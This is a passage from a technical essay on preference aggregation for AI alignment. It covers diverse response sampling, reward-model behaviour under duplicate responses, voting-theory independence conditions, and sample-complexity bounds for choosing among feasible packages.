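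A second experiment tested whether the wider choice affects what training can achieve. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and built three versions of the data:

- responses sampled independently from one model;
- PRISM's original responses, sampled independently from 21 models;
- responses from one model with negatively correlated sampling.

In each version, GPT-4o picked whichever response better fitted a target value, such as traditional values. The researchers then tried four methods of steering models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters towards that value. With independently sampled responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, even when the responses came from 21 models. With negatively correlated sampling, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.

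GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so the experiment compares the datasets fairly but doesn't show that people would prefer the trained models. Steering a model to one end of a dimension also differs from representing a population spread along it. The result does show that models could be trained to express traditional values, and that the standard way of collecting responses had hidden this. Neither a different training method nor the larger model made up for the missing responses, and more data helped only when it contained different kinds of answers.

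Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three responses from negatively correlated sampling and one default Llama response. PRISM had one annotator per prompt, but in Community Alignment at least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

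### How similar different models' answers are

Drawing responses from many models doesn't widen the choice much if the models give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests from real users and reported detailed results for 25 of them. For each of 100 requests, the study sampled 50 responses per model, converted them into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured the similarity of each pair, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

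*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this evidence. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open how much more alike the models' answers are than people's would be.

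They also found more variety in the metaphors. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, while others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Much of this variety came from five models that often offered several metaphors at once. Among responses that used a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river. The alternatives were therefore rare but present, and Schaeffer and colleagues could increase measured diversity just by changing the prompt. This is consistent with the success of negatively correlated sampling.

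Reward models can add to the uniformity. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each of several hundred responses and pairs of responses. Reward models' scores matched these judgements less well when people rated the responses similarly or disagreed about them. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores them 1 apart, training with β = 2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer by 7.4. More annotators per comparison would expose such errors, and a better-fitted reward model could correct them.

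### What pretraining leaves behind

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models of several sizes through both stages and found that the first generally establishes a model's values, while preference training rarely realigns them. This is expected given the penalty, since the first stage produces the reference policy. Different preference-training algorithms still led to different values, even with the same data.

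An earlier study, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), examined how firmly fine-tuning takes hold. The researchers divided a fine-tuning dataset into thirds and saved a copy of the model after training on each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models, training later copies on earlier answers was easier, as measured by a lower training loss. For Llama2-7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.167 going back from the third copy to the first and 0.235 going forward. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The measure is indirect, because the loss would also be lower if the earlier copies' answers were more predictable.

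A second test measured how quickly opposing training reverses fine-tuning. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first training started out better but declined faster during the second. The decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour.

Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones also declined faster. So did models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues explain this with a theorem that further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one, in inverse proportion to the datasets' sizes. The theorem assumes a particular statistical form for the data, which they call its main limitation. Their models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the trend with size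 may not extend to current ones. Their evidence also bears more on how long a policy lasts under further training than on which policies training can reach, since a behaviour that later training can easily undo was still attainable.

### Matching a population's spread of opinions

If a population is divided, a policy might represent it by giving each answer as often as people do. Many models can describe such a division better than they can reproduce it. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), earlier research found that a model's stated estimate of how opinions divide is closer to human surveys than the probabilities it assigns to the answers, which tend to concentrate on one or two options. But close agreement can be misleading. OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct's stated estimates matched opinion in Mongolia more closely than opinion in all but one of 66 countries and regions, because Mongolian opinion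 is spread almost evenly across the options.

Fine-tuning can bring a model's answer probabilities closer to survey results. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. The training objective was lowest when the model's probability for each answer equalled the share of respondents who chose it. On one question, 53.8% of respondents called education spending a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest ranked it lower or opposed it. A reward for the most popular answer would push the model towards always choosing "top priority".

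Jo measured the remaining gap with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how much probability has to move between answers and how far. On questions the model hadn't seen in training, the average distance fell from 0.22 for the original model to 0.13 for the trained model. Using the best single temperature for the original model reduced the distance only to 0.17, because temperature can spread probability more evenly but can't change which answer is most likely.

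Open-ended answers were harder to match. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, which 100 people had answered. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap, fine-tuning reduced the average distance on unseen questions from 0.74 to 0.67. The fine-tuned model gave no answer that matched a human one for about 20% of these questions, compared with about 30% for the original. The fine-tuned model also lost some of its creative ability. Jo tested only one small model, so these results don't show whether a larger one would do better.

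Training a model to represent some groups better can also change which groups it represents worst. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as 63 types of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. Each model then received extra training on the five groups it represented worst, with fewer than 1,200 examples. For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, misalignment fell by 16.8%, and representation improved for all five groups. But the groups it represented worst were now entirely different, with elderly Chinese people replacing the American groups. The training data covered only five groups, so a policy that served all 63 better may still have been feasible.

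## Restricting the options before or after preferences are combined

An organiser who knows which options are feasible can use that knowledge in two ways. In a *screen-first* procedure, people rank only the feasible options and the rule combines those rankings. In a *rank-first* procedure, people rank all the options, the rule combines their rankings into one collective ranking, and the organiser chooses the highest-ranked feasible option.

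Removing impossible options before combining preferences can lead to a different choice than removing them afterwards. Suppose three voters rank a first, b second and c third, two others rank b first, c second and a third, and c turns out to be impossible.

| Procedure | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-first: Borda count of all three | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| Screen-first: Borda count of a and b | 3 | 2 | – | a |

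The timing matters less than the names suggest. An organiser who learns after the vote that c is impossible can still strike it from every ballot and count again. If people would have ranked a and b the same way on a shorter ballot, the recount gives the same result as removing c before the vote. The more important decision is whether to let opinions about c affect the contest between a and b.

### Two kinds of independence

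Man and Takayama (2012), in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, define two conditions that explain the disagreement:

- *Independence of infeasible alternatives*: the choice from a feasible set depends only on people's preferences among the options in that set.
- *Independence of losing alternatives*: if some options become unavailable but at least one of the original winners remains, the remaining winners are the new choice.

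The screen-first Borda count meets the condition on infeasible alternatives, because it never uses opinions about c. It violates the condition on losing alternatives, because c came last and removing it changed the winner from b to a. The rank-first Borda count meets the condition on losing alternatives, because every choice comes from one fixed ranking and removing a loser changes nothing. However, it violates the condition on infeasible alternatives. If the two voters who rank b first move c to last place, so that their ranking is b, a, c, then a wins with 8 points to b's 7, even though no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

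No acceptable rule meets both conditions. Man and Takayama add a unanimity requirement, which says that the rule must choose one feasible option alone if everyone likes it at least as much as each of the others and, in each comparison, somebody strictly prefers it. With three or more options and no limit on what people may prefer, only a *serial dictatorship* meets all three, meaning that the rule chooses from one person's favourites, a second person breaks that person's ties, and so on.

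The proof that there must be a dictator is much like that of Arrow's theorem. Suppose three voters' preferences over x, y and z form a Condorcet cycle, and the rule chooses x, which only voter 1 prefers to z. If y becomes infeasible, independence of losing alternatives requires the rule to still choose x. Independence of infeasible alternatives then requires the same choice between x and z whenever only voter 1 prefers x to z, however the voters rank y. The rest of the proof extends voter 1's power to every other pair.

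Writers have often confused the two conditions. Man and Takayama point out that Arrow's formal condition concerns infeasible alternatives, while his examples, including the candidate who dies after the vote, violate independence of losing alternatives. Karni and Schmeidler (1976) gave the conditions more descriptive names in *Independence of Nonfeasible Alternatives, and Independence of Nonoptimal Alternatives*. Their condition on nonoptimal alternatives compares any feasible set with any larger one, whereas Man and Takayama compare each set only with the full list. Man and Takayama prove that their weaker version implies the stronger one when the other two requirements hold.

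### Rules that depend less on the losers

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) proves that every scoring rule, meaning every rule that gives points for places on a ballot, shares the Borda count's problem of depending on losing options. The paper's example amounts to six voters, of whom three rank the options a, c, b, two rank them b, a, c, and one ranks them c, b, a. If first place earns one point, second place earns s and last place earns none, then a scores 3 + 2s, b scores 2 + s and c scores 1 + 3s. Option a wins for any s between 0 and 1, but without c it only ties with b, because the voters divide three to three.

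Some majority-based rules do better. The *top cycle* is the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside it. Brandt and Harrenstein show that removing options outside this set never changes it. In the five-voter example, a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, so the top cycle contains only a, whether or not c is feasible. But the top cycle can contain several options, as in a Condorcet cycle, where it contains all three and the organiser still needs a way to choose among them. The result also doesn't apply if a member of the top cycle becomes infeasible.

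A more modest aim is to limit the cases in which the two procedures disagree. Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* describes a condition, proposed by Young and Levenglick, that deleting either the winner or the last-placed option must leave the order of the others unchanged. The Borda count fails this condition in the five-voter example, where deleting c reverses the order of b and a. Ranked pairs passes in the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, where its ranking is B, C, A. If A or B is impossible, a recount leaves the other two in the same order, but if C is impossible, a recount reverses the order of A and B, putting A ahead by 12 votes to 11. An organiser using ranked pairs would therefore need to worry only about an infeasible option in the middle of the ranking.

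### Should opinions about impossible options count?

Brandt and Harrenstein regard independence of infeasible alternatives as part of the basic framework of social choice, and look for other conditions to relax. Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, also favours it, for two reasons, though he acknowledges that not all theorists agree.

One argument for restricting the options before combining preferences is that preferences involving infeasible options may not mean much, because people can't easily judge what they can't imagine. A resident may have a firm opinion about an underground railway that no engineer has designed, but without a route, a price or a timetable, it is unclear what the opinion is about. This argument is weaker when the only obstacle is money. Residents can judge a third project as well as the other two, even if the town cannot afford it.

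Fishburn's other reason applies to every kind of limit. If impossible options count, somebody has to decide which of them to include, and that decision can change the winner. Adding c to a and b made b the winner. Suppose the organiser instead adds a different impossible option, d. The three supporters of a put d between a and b, and the two supporters of b put it last, so a wins by 8 points to 4. No vote can settle which list of options is correct, because the result of that vote could also depend on which options it listed.

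Supporters of the Borda count reply that these rankings contain information about how strongly voters feel. The two voters who prefer b to a rank another option between a and b, while the three who prefer a to b rank a directly above b. If each step down a ballot counts as one unit of preference, b's supporters contribute 2 × 2 = 4 units and a's supporters contribute 3 × 1 = 3, which accounts for b's one-point lead.

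Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. He proposes a weaker condition. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, explains that it allows the result between two candidates to depend on how many candidates each voter ranks between them, as well as on their order. Maskin proves that only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with several others that nearly all familiar voting rules meet.

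According to Maskin, the weaker condition still rules out vote-splitting, in which B would beat C if everyone ranked A low, but loses to C when some voters rank A high and A takes support from B. But the condition compares different ballots over the same list of candidates. An organiser can't use it to decide which impossible options belong on the list, so Fishburn's second objection remains.

Intensity can also be measured without asking about infeasible options. Osborne (1976), in *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare*, splits independence into three requirements. A collective ranking of some options must depend only on individual tastes (*individualism*), only on the order of people's preferences (*ordinalism*), and not on anything outside those options (*localism*). Maskin's complaint is about ordinalism. An organiser could drop ordinalism and keep localism by asking people to rate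 the feasible options. If each of a's three supporters rates a at 6 and b at 5, while each of b's two supporters rates b at 10 and a at 0, b wins by 35 points to 18 without anyone rating c. Fishburn's condition similarly allows data on intensity, so long as the data concern feasible options.

One person's rating of 10 may not mean the same as another's, and people can exaggerate their ratings. But people can also exaggerate when they rank impossible options. If the three supporters of a claimed to prefer c to b, the Borda scores would be a 6, b 4 and c 5, and a would win. They would not risk getting c, because c is impossible.

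The best argument for rank-first is about consistency rather than intensity. Brandt and Harrenstein describe a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. Most people would find this odd, and the screen-first Borda count can make a group switch in the same way. The economist Amartya Sen has defended some choices of this kind, such as that of a modest guest who avoids the largest slice of cake and so takes a particular slice only when a larger one is available. Brandt and Harrenstein reply that the guest is really choosing between pairs, each a slice and what it leaves for others.

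The inconsistency is more serious if the collective choice is meant to identify what is just. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, examines a rule by Allan Gibbard that protects individual rights. The rule meets the condition on infeasible alternatives but violates the one on nonoptimal alternatives. Karni concludes that under such a rule, what is just depends on what is feasible.

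For a practical decision between a and b, Fishburn's objections seem stronger than this one, because the winner should not depend on which impossible options happened to be listed. This is a reason not to count opinions about impossible options, but a town can still collect and publish them if it strikes those options from the ballots before counting.

### Near-duplicate options

Removing infeasible options does not remove duplicates, which can distort the result just as much. In the five-voter example, every voter ranks c immediately below b. Suppose all three options are feasible, b is a bus route, and c is the same route with one stop fewer. The majority elects a when c is left out, but the Borda count elects b when c is included. The two voters who seemed to prefer b strongly may only have ranked two versions of the same route above a.

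Supporters of b could therefore help it by nominating a slightly worse copy. Fishburn discusses sponsors who nominate an option they don't expect to win in order to help another. He treats this mainly as a problem for the nomination process, since independence of infeasible alternatives doesn't cover how an option gets onto the list.

Reward models have the same weakness because, in the idealised case described earlier, a fitted model ranks responses by their Borda scores. Suppose a, b and c are responses to one prompt, c is b with a typing error, and annotators have the same preferences as the five voters. If developers compare only a and b, the fitted reward of a is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If they compare all three responses equally often, the fitted reward of b is higher than that of a by about 0.31. The model then predicts that 58% of annotators prefer b to a, although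 only 40% do. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of b against a by about 1.8. Without c, it would have multiplied the odds of a against b by 2.25.

Duplicate responses can matter even when annotators are indifferent between them. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response q to p, 60% prefer q to r, and 75% prefer p to r. The table gives each response's chance of beating a randomly chosen response, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

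| Responses in the data | Borda score of p | Borda score of q | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q and r | 0.550 | 0.567 | q |
| p, q, r and a paraphrase of r | 0.600 | 0.575 | p |

Most annotators still prefer q to both p and r. But p does better than q against r, and the data now contain r twice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is likely with language models because a model tends to produce a few substantive answers in many wordings. The number of versions of an answer therefore reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses as well as what people prefer. Developers can often merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

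Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so responses in a crowded region each get less weight. If r and its paraphrase each get half the weight that r had alone, the scores in the table return to 0.550 and 0.567. Developers no longer have to identify duplicates, but they do have to define a numerical measure of how similar two responses are.

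The guarantee for this repair also assumes that preferences change gradually as responses change, so nearly identical responses should divide annotators almost evenly. The typing error breaks this assumption, because everyone prefers the correct version. If b and its faulty copy each get a quarter of the weight and a gets half, b still has a higher Borda score than a (0.575 versus 0.550).

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers record only which response won each comparison, not the size of the majority. Fitting rewards to these labels follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. This puts a first in the example with the typing error and q first in the example with the paraphrase. Duplicates can still change the result, however. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, adding a copy of C gives B a second victory and puts it first.

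### Three ways to choose a package

When a decision covers several linked issues, the feasible set is a list of packages, and an organiser can combine preferences in at least three ways. In the town, 70 residents want the library, 60 want the bus route and 55 want the playground. Following the majority on every issue would approve all three projects, one more than the budget allows.

A *sequential* procedure settles the issues one at a time. It follows the majority on each issue unless earlier decisions rule that answer out. The town approves the first two projects it considers and has to reject the third, so the result depends on the order in which it considers them.

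| Project decided last | Result (library, bus route, playground) | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | yes, yes, no | 58.3% |
| Bus route | yes, no, yes | 55.0% |
| Library | no, yes, yes | 48.3% |

If the town decides on the playground, then the bus route, then the library, it rejects its most popular project. It could instead decide the issue with the largest majority first, much as ranked pairs gives priority to the largest majorities when ranking options. This finds the best package in this example, but it can fail when projects differ in cost. Suppose the library costs as much as the other two projects together and uses up the whole budget, and 65 residents want each of the other two. Starting with the library gives (yes, no, no), which matches 70 + 35 + 35 = 140 answers, while (no, yes, yes) matches 30 + 65 + 65 = 160.

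The advantage of sequential voting is that a resident who wants the bus route only if the library goes ahead can wait for the decision on the library before voting on the route. If everyone instead votes yes or no on all the questions at once, she has to guess whether the library will go ahead.

A *nearest-package* procedure starts from the majority's answer to every issue and picks the feasible package that differs from those answers on the fewest issues. In the town, three packages each differ from (yes, yes, yes) on one issue. The procedure treats them as equal, although their scores range from 48.3% to 58.3%.

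The procedure can also choose the worse of two packages. Suppose the three projects have their original support, the library again costs as much as the other two together, and the town must spend all of a grant equal to the library's cost. Only (no, yes, yes) and (yes, no, no) are feasible. The first differs from the majority on one issue and the second on two, so the procedure chooses the first, although it scores 48.3% and the second scores 51.7%.

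This happens because the majorities differ in size. The library has a lead of 70 − 30 = 40 votes, the bus route a lead of 20 and the playground a lead of 10. Each time a package goes against the majority on an issue, the number of answers it matches falls by the lead on that issue. The package (yes, yes, yes) matches 185 answers. Rejecting only the library lowers this to 185 − 40 = 145, and rejecting only the other two projects lowers it to 185 − 20 − 10 = 155.

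*Direct scoring* compares the feasible packages and chooses the one that agrees with the most answers. In the original example, it chooses the library and the bus route, which agree with 58.3% of answers, whatever order the issues are taken in. The calculation with leads shows that this is equivalent to choosing the nearest package with each issue weighted by its lead in votes. Weighting all issues equally is defensible mainly when the organiser knows which side won each vote but not by how much.

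### Qiu's model of direct scoring

Qiu turns direct scoring into a general model. Each issue in a set has N possible outcomes, and every person has a ranking of the outcomes of every issue. The organiser sees only a sample of these rankings, so nobody has to give an opinion on every issue. To draw one item, the organiser picks an issue at random, with more important issues more likely to be picked, then picks a person at random and records that person's ranking of the outcomes. The sample is a list of pairs (o₁, i₁), (o₂, i₂) and so on, where o₁ is somebody's ranking on issue i₁.

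A *mechanism* in this model is a function that takes such a sample and returns one member of the candidate space. With yes/no issues, Qiu's *majority vote mechanism* returns the package C that maximises

(1/n) Σ 1[C(iₖ) = oₖ],

where n is the size of the sample and the bracketed term is 1 if the package agrees with the kth answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the town collects ten answers, with 3 to 1 in favour of the library, 2 to 1 in favour of the bus route and 3 to 0 in favour of the playground. The package of all three projects would match eight answers, but it lies outside the candidate space. The library and the playground match 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, more than any other affordable package, so the mechanism returns that pair. If there is only one issue and both answers are feasible, the mechanism is ordinary majority rule.

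When issues have more than two outcomes, a package can partly agree with a person's ranking. Qiu's *scoring mechanism* therefore uses a function s(o, C(i)) to measure how well the collective ranking C(i) fits an individual ranking o, and returns the package with the highest average score. Given a large enough sample, both mechanisms come close to the best feasible outcome.

The choice of s determines whether opinions about impossible options count. Suppose the five voters are again a sample on one issue, and the candidate space contains only the two rankings that put the impossible option, c, last: a, b, c and b, a, c. If s is the number of Borda points that a voter gives to the collective ranking's top option, b, a, c wins by 7 to 6. If s is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, a, b, c wins by 11 to 10. Under this second s, opinions about c can't affect which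 candidate wins, because the candidates differ only in how they order a and b. Qiu's model can therefore represent either side of the debate over infeasible options.

Like average agreement in general, the model cannot account for preferences that link one issue to another. To include such preferences, an organiser would have to ask people about whole packages, and there may be far too many packages for that.

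### What the search costs

Direct scoring gives the highest score by definition, but finding the winning package can be slow. With m yes/no issues there are 2^m packages. A computer that checked a million packages per second would take about a second to check them all for 20 issues, but more than 36,000 years for 60. Qiu leaves computational tractability to future work.

The difficulty depends on the form of the limits as well as the number of packages. The table compares the work required for 40 projects. A project's lead is its yes votes minus its no votes.

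| Limits on the package | A sufficient method | Work for 40 projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follow the majority on each project | 40 decisions |
| At most ten projects | Take up to ten projects with the largest positive leads | Sorting 40 numbers |
| A budget of 1,000 units and projects of different cost | Fill in a table of best results for smaller problems | About 40,000 entries |
| Arbitrary incompatibilities | Check every package | About 1.1 trillion packages |

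The method for budgets, known as dynamic programming, avoids listing packages. Let G(j, b) be the largest total lead that the town can get from the first j projects with b units of money. If project j costs c and has lead g, then

G(j, b) = max{G(j − 1, b), G(j − 1, b − c) + g},

where the second option applies only if b is at least c. The town either leaves out project j or builds it and spends what remains on the earlier ones. Each entry takes one comparison, and the final entry gives the best result.

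No such shortcut is known for arbitrary incompatibilities. Even if each rule only forbids some pair of projects, finding the best compatible set is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Software for such problems often succeeds on practical cases with hundreds of issues, but organisers can't count on it. Sequential voting can run into the same problem, because before the town accepts an answer, it has to check that some feasible package contains that answer and all the earlier ones. With complicated rules, this check can be just as hard.

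Using rankings increases the number of combinations further. With ten issues and five outcomes each, there are 120 possible rankings per issue and about 6 × 10²⁰ combinations. If every combination is feasible, an organiser can treat each issue separately and score only 1,200 rankings. The search takes much more computation when feasibility constraints link the issues.

Developers of language models start from one setting of the parameters and improve it in small steps, so they may not reach the best feasible outcome. The resulting loss is an *optimisation error*, which is separate from the approximation and estimation errors. Better search could reduce it without a larger feasible set or more annotators.

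Searching in small steps also restricts which rules developers can use. The number of comparisons on which a reward model agrees with annotators usually stays the same after a tiny adjustment and then jumps, so it gives little guidance on how to adjust the model. The standard Bradley–Terry training objective changes smoothly, but it aggregates preferences differently. With the five voters as annotators, the ranking a, b, c agrees with 11 of their 15 comparisons, more than any other ranking. The fitted rewards put b first and agree with only 10. Using the smooth objective here changes the winner from a to b, even if the search finds the exact optimum.

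## How large the feasible set should be

A designer can often enlarge the feasible set. A council can borrow money for a third project, and a developer can train a larger model or give a reward model more information about each response. If the new set contains everything in the old one, its best outcome is at least as good as the old set's best, so the approximation error falls or stays the same. In the table, each set contains the one above it.

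| Packages the town may choose | Best package | Average agreement | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only (yes, no, no) and (no, yes, yes) | Library | 51.7% | 10.0 points |
| At most two projects | Library and bus route | 58.3% | 3.3 points |
| All eight | All three projects | 61.7% | 0 |

The gain from enlarging the feasible set depends on which options the designer adds. If the council's only addition to the first set were the option of building nothing, the library would still be the best package. Besides costing more money, a larger set requires the organiser to have more data to choose well from it. For reward models, it can also expose disagreements that no single score can express.

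### When a small set does better

Suppose the council can afford all three projects but can't ask everyone. For each project, it collects an odd number of answers from randomly chosen residents and follows the majority. If a share p of residents want a project and the sample favours it with probability q, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For the library, p is 0.7. With one answer, q is also 0.7, so the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09 = 58%. The table averages this over the three projects.

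| Answers per project | Expected agreement | Expected estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 8.2 points |
| 5 | 56.0% | 5.6 points |
| 15 | 58.4% | 3.2 points |
| 25 | 59.4% | 2.3 points |

A council that committed to the library and the bus route without asking anyone would get 58.3%. The larger set overtakes this only at about 15 answers per project. But a council that committed to the bus route and the playground would get 48.3%, less than the larger set achieves with one answer per project. A small set is therefore an advantage only if somebody already has good reason to think its packages are good.

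The winning package also tends to match the sample better than it matches the whole town. In the earlier poll of 20 residents, the library and the playground matched 58.3% of the sample's answers but only 55.0% of the town's, while the library and the bus route matched 55.0% of the sample's and 58.3% of the town's. The more varied the packages a council can choose from, the more likely one of them is to fit the sample by luck, which statisticians call *overfitting*.

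### VC dimension

Qiu assesses this risk with the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, a standard measure in learning theory, rather than the number of packages, which is a poor guide to it. For yes/no issues, the VC dimension is the largest number of issues on which the set contains every possible combination of answers.

If all eight packages are feasible, the town can answer its three questions in every possible way, so the VC dimension is 3. If it can approve at most two projects, it can't choose (yes, yes, yes), but it can still approve both, either one or neither of any two projects, so the VC dimension is 2. If only (yes, no, no) and (no, yes, yes) are feasible, the town can still approve or reject any single project, but only two of the four combinations are possible for any two projects, so the VC dimension is 1. For example, the bus route and the playground must either both go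 ahead or both be rejected.

A huge set can have a modest VC dimension. If a town may build at most ten of 40 projects, it has about 1.2 billion packages to choose from, but the VC dimension is only 10. Even an infinite set can have a VC dimension of 1. Suppose a council decides only a cost limit and approves every proposal below it. Given two proposals with different costs, it can approve both, neither or only the cheaper one, but never only the more expensive one.

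### How much data a larger set needs

For a sample of n answers and a set of yes/no packages with VC dimension d, Qiu proves that if

n ≥ (c/ε²) · d · (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every package's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population. Here c is a positive constant.

Under this condition, the package that agrees most with the sample is at most 2ε worse than the best package in the set, because the sample can overrate the chosen package by ε and underrate the best one by ε. The poll of 20 residents overrated the chosen package, the library and the playground, by 3.3 points and underrated the best one, the library and the bus route, by the same amount. The loss could have been as large as 6.7 points, but it was 3.3 because the chosen package led the best one by 3.3 points in the sample.

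The proof turns the vote into a familiar machine learning problem. It starts with the case where all residents agree on every issue. Each package is then right or wrong on each issue, just as a spam filter is right or wrong on each email. An existing theorem about classifiers that sort items into two groups gives the bound.

To allow for disagreement, Qiu splits each issue into two copies. The library accounts for a third of the town's questions. The correct answer is "yes" on one copy, which has a weight of 0.7/3, or 23.3%, and "no" on the other, which has a weight of 0.3/3, or 10%. A package that includes the library is right on the first copy and wrong on the second, so its score is the same as before the split. The VC dimension doesn't change either, because every package has the same answer on both copies. The theorem for unanimous residents therefore also applies when residents disagree.

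Qiu doesn't specify c, so a council can't use the formula to calculate how many answers to collect, but it can use the formula to compare one situation with another. The table starts with a town that may build at most two projects, wants ε to be 5 percentage points, and accepts a 5% risk that the guarantee fails.

| Change | Required sample is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Only (yes, no, no) and (no, yes, yes) are feasible | 0.45 |
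| All eight packages are feasible | 1.6 |
| ε is 2.5 points instead of 5 | 4.4 |
| The risk of failure is 0.5% instead of 5% | 1.3 |

The required sample grows slightly faster than the VC dimension. Halving the error increases the sample much more than adding the eighth package does, and raising the confidence increases it only a little. These ratios compare samples that are large enough for any population, so a particular town may need far fewer answers.

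The bound also assumes that answers are independent. If 20 residents each answer three questions, their 60 answers may contain less information than 60 answers from 60 people. Preference datasets have the same problem. In Community Alignment, each annotator made about 65 comparisons on average.

A reward model that adds up k weighted features of a response has a VC dimension of at most k on comparisons. A neural network can have a VC dimension so large that the bound would require more comparisons than any developer has. Large networks often generalise well anyway, so the bound is a poor guide to how much data they need in practice.

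### Rankings, candidates and free text

For Qiu's scoring mechanism on m issues with N outcomes each, a sufficient sample is

n ≥ (c/ε²) · (m N log N + log(1/δ)).

The main term comes from the number of possible combinations of rankings, (N!)^m, but the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of that number. For ten issues, increasing the outcomes per issue from three to five multiplies N log N by about 2.4 and the number of combinations by about 10 trillion. A larger set can therefore increase the computation needed for an exhaustive search much more than the amount of data needed.

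This formula doesn't account for limits on which rankings can go together, so it gives the same figure for a small set as for the full one. Qiu's more general theorem uses *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the scores in a set can match random noise. The theorem can give a lower data requirement when limits link the issues.

If people vote once on a list of candidates, the voting rule affects how many more votes an organiser must sample to predict the winner when the list gets longer. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) examines how many are needed for a given confidence, assuming the winner has a clear margin. If only first places count, the number doesn't depend on how many candidates there are. For instant runoff with m candidates, a sample proportional to m²(m + log(1/δ)) is enough, where δ is the risk of error. At a 5% risk, going from five candidates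 to ten multiplies this upper bound by 6.5, though the number of votes actually needed may grow more slowly.

A set of options can have finite complexity even when nobody can list them all. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) measures the complexity of a set of free-text statements by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of people whom the statements can split in every possible way into those who like a statement to some chosen degree and those who don't.

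Suppose opinions lie on a line and people like statements more the closer they are to their own position. Among any three people, a statement that appeals to the outer two also appeals to the one in the middle, so the VC dimension is 2, however many statements someone could write. When the dimension is finite, the method in *Generative Social Choice* can guarantee a form of proportional representation with queries of limited size.

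### Accurate choice from a poor set

Qiu's guarantees compare the chosen outcome only with the best feasible one. If only (yes, no, no) and (no, yes, yes) are feasible, the town needs less than half as much data as when it may build any two projects. With enough answers it will reliably choose the library, but building all three projects would match 10 points more of what residents want. If only one package were feasible, the estimation error would be zero without any poll, however unpopular the package was.

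Likewise, if annotators see only secular replies to a grieving user, more comparisons can only identify the best secular reply more accurately.

An organiser choosing between several feasible sets can test them on answers held back from the sample. For each set, the organiser finds the package that best fits the remaining answers, then checks how well it matches the ones held back. A set will tend to score badly if it has no good packages or is too large for the amount of data. This test helps the organiser choose between the available sets, but the result may still be far from the best conceivable outcome.

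### Cycles that a richer reward model can see

A reward model bases its score on a *representation*, a list of numbers that describes the response. Two responses with the same representation must get the same score. A richer representation distinguishes more responses, so the model can rank them in more ways. Dong, Yu and Poupart study what happens when the extra comparisons contain Condorcet cycles in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).

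The usual training loss for a reward model is cross-entropy, which measures how well the model predicts annotators' choices. Even a model that predicts exactly what share of annotators prefer one response to another has some loss, because annotators disagree. The *excess loss* is the reward model's loss above this minimum.

For a pair of responses, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the first and q the share that the reward model predicts. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the representation can't distinguish from this one. Dong, Yu and Poupart prove that

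excess loss = average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q),

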